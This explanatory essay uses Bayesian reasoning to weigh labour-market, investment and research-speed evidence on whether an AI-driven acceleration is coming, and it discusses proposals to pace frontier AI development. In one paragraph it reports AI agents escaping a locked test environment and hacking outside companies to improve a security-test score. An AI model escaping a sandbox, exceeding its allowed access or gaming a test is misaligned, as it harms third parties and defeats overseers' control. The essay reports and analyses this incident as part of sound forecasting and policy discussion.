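Recent disruption is weak evidence either way. A shortage of entry-level jobs is somewhat more likely if a Singularity is near, but normal unemployment and productivity figures are somewhat more likely if it isn't. How strong each piece of evidence is depends on what else could have caused it.

### Three explanations for the same facts

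AI might be about to improve itself so quickly that, within a few years, technology changes faster than people can follow (acceleration). It might instead be a large but ordinary technology, like electricity, which transforms work over decades while economic growth stays at a few per cent a year. Or there might be a boom, in which companies spend money and stop hiring because they expect abilities AI won't have for a long time, and much of the spending then collapses. These possibilities can overlap, since the internet was both a boom and a lasting technology, but the reasoning is easier to follow if they stay separate.

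Each explanation accounts for a fall in hiring. If acceleration is coming, AI can probably already do much of a junior programmer's work. An ordinary technology could also do that work. In a boom, managers might stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon.

The probabilities in this example are hypothetical and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose acceleration is coming in 200 of 1,000 possible worlds, a starting probability of 20%. Suppose also that entry-level employment falls in 70% of those 200 worlds, or 140, and in 50% of the other 800, or 400. Acceleration is coming in 140 of the 540 worlds where employment falls, so seeing it fall raises the probability from 20% to about 26%.

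Unemployment and productivity have also stayed ordinary. Suppose they do so in half of the 140 worlds with acceleration and in 80% of the 400 without it. Then 70 worlds with acceleration and 320 without it match both observations, and the probability of acceleration falls to 18%, slightly below where it started.

The table splits the worlds without acceleration into 500 with an ordinary technology and 300 with a boom. It also adds the record spending on data centres, on the assumption that companies would spend this much in 90% of worlds with acceleration or a boom but only 50% of worlds with an ordinary technology.

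| After taking account of | Acceleration | Ordinary technology | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Falling entry-level employment | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| Ordinary unemployment and productivity | 18% | 51% | 31% |
| Record spending on data centres | 23% | 37% | 40% |

The spending on data centres makes acceleration more probable, but it also makes a boom the most probable of the three explanations. Comparing acceleration only with an ordinary technology leaves out the boom, and so makes the spending look like much better evidence of a Singularity than it is.

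### Other inputs, and counting one fact twice

The answer depends on the assumptions. The next table leaves out the data centres. In each pair of numbers, the first is the probability of the observation if acceleration is coming, and the second is the probability if it isn't.

| Starting probability | Entry-level employment falls | Unemployment and productivity stay ordinary | Final probability |
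|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.8 | 32% |
| 20% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8 | 26% |
| 20% | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 8% |

How likely someone thinks an accelerating transition is depends mostly on the probability they started with. Two people who start at 5% and 50% will still disagree almost as much after seeing the same employment figures, so their disagreement must come from something other than the figures, such as their views on whether AI research can speed itself up.

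Students are leaving computer science largely because graduates can't find jobs. Once someone knows about the shortage of first jobs, the fall in enrolment is probably about as likely with acceleration as without it, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and it should barely change the probability of acceleration. Counting it as separate evidence would make the estimate too high. If the job shortage, the fall in enrolment and companies blaming AI for layoffs each counted separately with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the probability would rise from 20% to 26%, then 33%, then 41%.

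The same mistake can also lower the estimate. Unemployment and productivity both look ordinary partly because AI is still a small part of the economy, so the example counts them as one observation. Counting them separately, each at 0.5 against 0.8, would give 12% instead of 18%.

### Do institutions fail first?

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen claims that the date to worry about is when people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about machines, which could come well before machines surpass us. This claim doesn't depend on the post's curve fit. Pedersen thinks this "social singularity" is already under way.

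The examples are real, but most of them fit other explanations at least as well. American employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025 and cited AI for over 55,000 of them, or about 5%. Announced layoffs had also passed 1.1 million in five earlier years since 1993. The ten largest companies made up 40.7% of the value of the S&P 500 share index, more than at the peak of the dot-com boom, and share prices were as high relative to long-run earnings as in 1999. The comparison with 1999 supports a boom as the explanation, because a crash followed.

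Pedersen also points out that less than a third of AI research is reproducible and that under 5% of researchers share their code. Without earlier figures, nobody can tell whether either share is falling. Surveys do suggest that attitudes are changing, with use of AI up 13% in a year and confidence in it down 18%, but people can distrust a technology and still be able to govern it.

The case that governments are failing to keep up is stronger. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI to 2027. The United States revoked its 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, then issued another in December that tried to override state laws. Some of this reflects a change of president rather than an inability to keep up. Still, Dario Amodei also complains that political institutions are too slow, comparing them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The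 Lord of the Rings*.

Events in 2026 give Pedersen some further support. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that in September the Trump administration's new AI framework still had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. By then, though, a Senate subcommittee had opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, so government oversight was slow compared with software but had not collapsed.

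Institutions will fall behind any technology that changes faster than laws do. They could fall behind AI even if it improved at a steady pace or were about to stop improving. British politics was slow to adapt to factories, and no Singularity followed. Institutional failure is therefore some evidence of how dangerous an acceleration would be, but much weaker evidence about whether one is coming.

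### Disruption caused by expectation

Pedersen notes that companies are cutting jobs because of what AI might do, not what it does. He takes this as a sign that the social singularity has arrived before the technical one. That motive also makes the job cuts hard to use as evidence, because fear of a Singularity causes disruption whether or not one is coming.

Suppose a bank's managers stop hiring graduates because they read that AI will soon do all office work. They would have done the same if the article had been wrong, so their decision is evidence that people believe in rapid progress, but not that the belief is true. IBM's 2023 hiring slowdown is a similar case, because its chief executive justified it with a five-year forecast.

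Staff at AI companies can see models that the public can't, so their alarm should count for more than a bank manager's. But these employees see many of the same internal results and talk to one another, so their fears aren't independent pieces of evidence.

Expectations of rapid AI progress can help bring it about, because investors who hold them pay for chips, and more chips make rapid progress more likely. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar loop in which AI companies' revenue pays for more computing power. A hiring freeze has no such effect. Investment driven by expectations is therefore weak evidence for acceleration, while job losses driven by expectations are hardly any evidence for it.

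### Can disruption act as a brake?

Disruption might even make a Singularity less likely. If AI took many people's jobs, they would have less to spend, and companies would have fewer customers for what the machines produced. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 leave out this effect.

The evidence on demand for AI is mixed. Nolan reports that 56.1% of American businesses in data from the payments company Ramp were paying for AI in August 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points from July. Among the heaviest 1% of spenders, monthly spending per employee fell by almost 10%, though that sample is small and August is a quiet month. The price of a given amount of AI output had also dropped by 41% since March. But Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early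 2026. Weak demand may start to slow AI's growth, but it wasn't doing so in early 2026.

A political backlash is easier to see. In September 2026, Education Week reported that New York City had announced a ban on generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all its pupils. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a moratorium on data centres. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes the summer's hacking incidents as a "warning shot".

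Banning AI in schools reduces its use but does nothing to stop a laboratory from using AI to build better AI. A moratorium on data centres would hinder that research, because it needs chips. Most of the backlash so far has been against the use of AI, so it would delay economic growth more than it would delay an intelligence explosion.

Incidents can also slow the companies directly. After the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman said OpenAI had been forced to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

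### Slowing down on purpose

A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities might then advance beyond anyone's power to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

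By one count, the signers included 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the employees who didn't sign may never have been asked. The letter is reasonable evidence that well-informed people take acceleration seriously, but the signers could agree on the request and still disagree widely about how soon acceleration will come.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. To limit the speed of self-improvement, they would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The fifth principle is to pace the frontier as a whole.

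Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the pretraining delay.

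In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate what these steps would achieve.

| Step | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
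| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months; about 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the postponed model then benefits from the improvements. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than two or three days. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again to each new model, but researchers can still work with the previous model, which is only a little worse.

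Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They used the same AI Futures Project model, so their results aren't independent confirmation. The model assumes a strong feedback loop, so these figures show what a slowdown would do if acceleration is coming, but can't help decide whether it is.

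Critics think Anthropic's measures slow development far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) likens the plan to driving near a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. In its example, self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude, so six waits of 14 days would add at most twelve weeks. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use its chips for later stages of training anyway, which nobody outside the company can easily check.

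Competition, however, discourages companies from slowing down. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma: everyone might be safer if all of them slowed down, but each is better off going fast, whatever the others do. Amodei says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause soon and try hard for an agreement with China, because he thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead.

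A government that slowed AI down would also risk a stock market crash, because about 40% of the American market now depends on AI, according to Axios. Disruption has so far led to many proposals to slow AI development, but the measures companies have adopted would delay any Singularity by only weeks.

If governments do adopt strong restraints, a lack of dramatic change by 2030 will be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the feedback loop was always too weak or that people stopped it.

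### Calm before a sudden change

A calm economy is also weak evidence, because how much it counts against acceleration depends on whether takeoff would be gradual or sudden. In the worked example, ordinary unemployment and productivity had a 50% chance if acceleration is coming. That figure could be the average of two equally likely cases, with the economy having a 20% chance of looking ordinary by now if takeoff is gradual and an 80% chance, the same as with no acceleration, if it is sudden.

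Before considering economic statistics, we give gradual and sudden acceleration a probability of 13% each. Ordinary statistics lower the probability of gradual acceleration to just under 4% and raise that of sudden acceleration slightly, to 14%. A calm economy is therefore a good reason to expect less upheaval overall, but it doesn't make sudden acceleration any less likely.

Public disruption could also level off while AI continued to speed up research inside companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), suggests that releasing ever more capable models may become so unpopular that companies keep the best ones to themselves for fear of how governments would react. Patel proposes that Amodei's waiting period begin only once a company has released the model to the public. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough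 to release a model, it certainly shouldn't let the model build its successor.

### Preparing before the evidence is in

Weak evidence doesn't mean people should wait to prepare. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a statement urging preparation (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. The signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026).

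Because the statement uses the word "may", people could sign it while doubting that this will happen, if they still wanted governments to be ready. It is therefore not a forecast, and its long list of signers is weak evidence for a Singularity. Korinek argued for acting early because "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." He added that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

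Preparing for acceleration can be worthwhile even if the probability is fairly low. If the chance of acceleration is 18%, preparation that costs $1 billion and helps only if acceleration comes is worth buying if it would then prevent more than about $5.6 billion of harm. At a 4% chance, it would have to prevent about $25 billion. Some preparation, such as better data on hiring or help for graduates who can't find a first job, doesn't depend on this calculation because it would also be useful if AI proved to be an ordinary technology or the boom failed. A long halt to AI research would have much larger downsides, including any delay to medical progress, so justifying it would take stronger evidence or a much larger danger.

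### What would tell the explanations apart

The speed of AI research is the most telling observation, because acceleration consists of AI speeding it up.

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts earlier. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It found that faster growth in computing didn't explain the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. It also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

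Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a larger speedup in research work. Progress comes partly from more chips, whose growth hasn't sped up, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of the work, so the work must have sped up four- to ninefold. Good ideas also run out faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about twelvefold.

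The calculation depends heavily on the doubling. METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. On Cotra's assumptions, a figure of 1.4 would require researchers' work to have sped up only about threefold, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

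In the worked example, suppose a doubling had a 60% chance of having appeared by now if acceleration is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Seeing one would raise the probability of acceleration from 18% to 40%, a far larger change than the employment figures produced. If measurement errors raised the chance of seeing a doubling without acceleration to 40%, the probability of acceleration would rise to only 25%. The reliability of METR's number therefore matters a good deal.

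The finding can be evidence for acceleration even though Lifland and colleagues had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely it was under one view than under the other. If a forecaster who expected acceleration gave it a 4% chance and a sceptic gave it 1%, it should make the first forecaster's view four times as credible, relative to the sceptic's, as it was before.

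Over the next year or two, several other measurements could help.

| Measurement | Acceleration | Ordinary technology | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research at several companies | Keeps rising | Levels off | Proves smaller than reported |
| Progress in batteries, materials and robots | Several times faster | Slightly faster | Unchanged |
| Jobs that firms have cut or left unfilled | Losses spread to experienced staff | New kinds of work replace many of them | Firms hire people again |
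| Customers' spending on AI | Keeps multiplying | Grows steadily | Falls far short of what data centres cost |

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring progress in fields of physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in one calendar year once AI could do all their scientists' thinking. This measure would directly test the belief, held by many people who expect human-level AI soon, that the physical world will change slowly. The signal would come late, though, because no one can be sure of an advance such as a better battery until it has left the laboratory.

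Earlier evidence could come from the parts of research that are hard to score. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI is slow to learn which results will be useful outside the test. In the adapted model, AI outperforms top experts at nearly everything in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That twenty-month delay is several times as long as the delay from any waiting period Amodei proposed. The later date becomes more believable if AI keeps doing well on tests but researchers find that its ideas rarely work in practice.

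The best evidence on employment will come from firms that cut staff because they expected AI to do the work. If it can't, they will have to hire people again, as they would once a boom ended. If they still don't need the staff two years later, and output hasn't fallen, AI has probably replaced those workers. Even that wouldn't distinguish an accelerating transition from the effects of an ordinary technology, unless the same thing happened in one occupation after another, faster each time.
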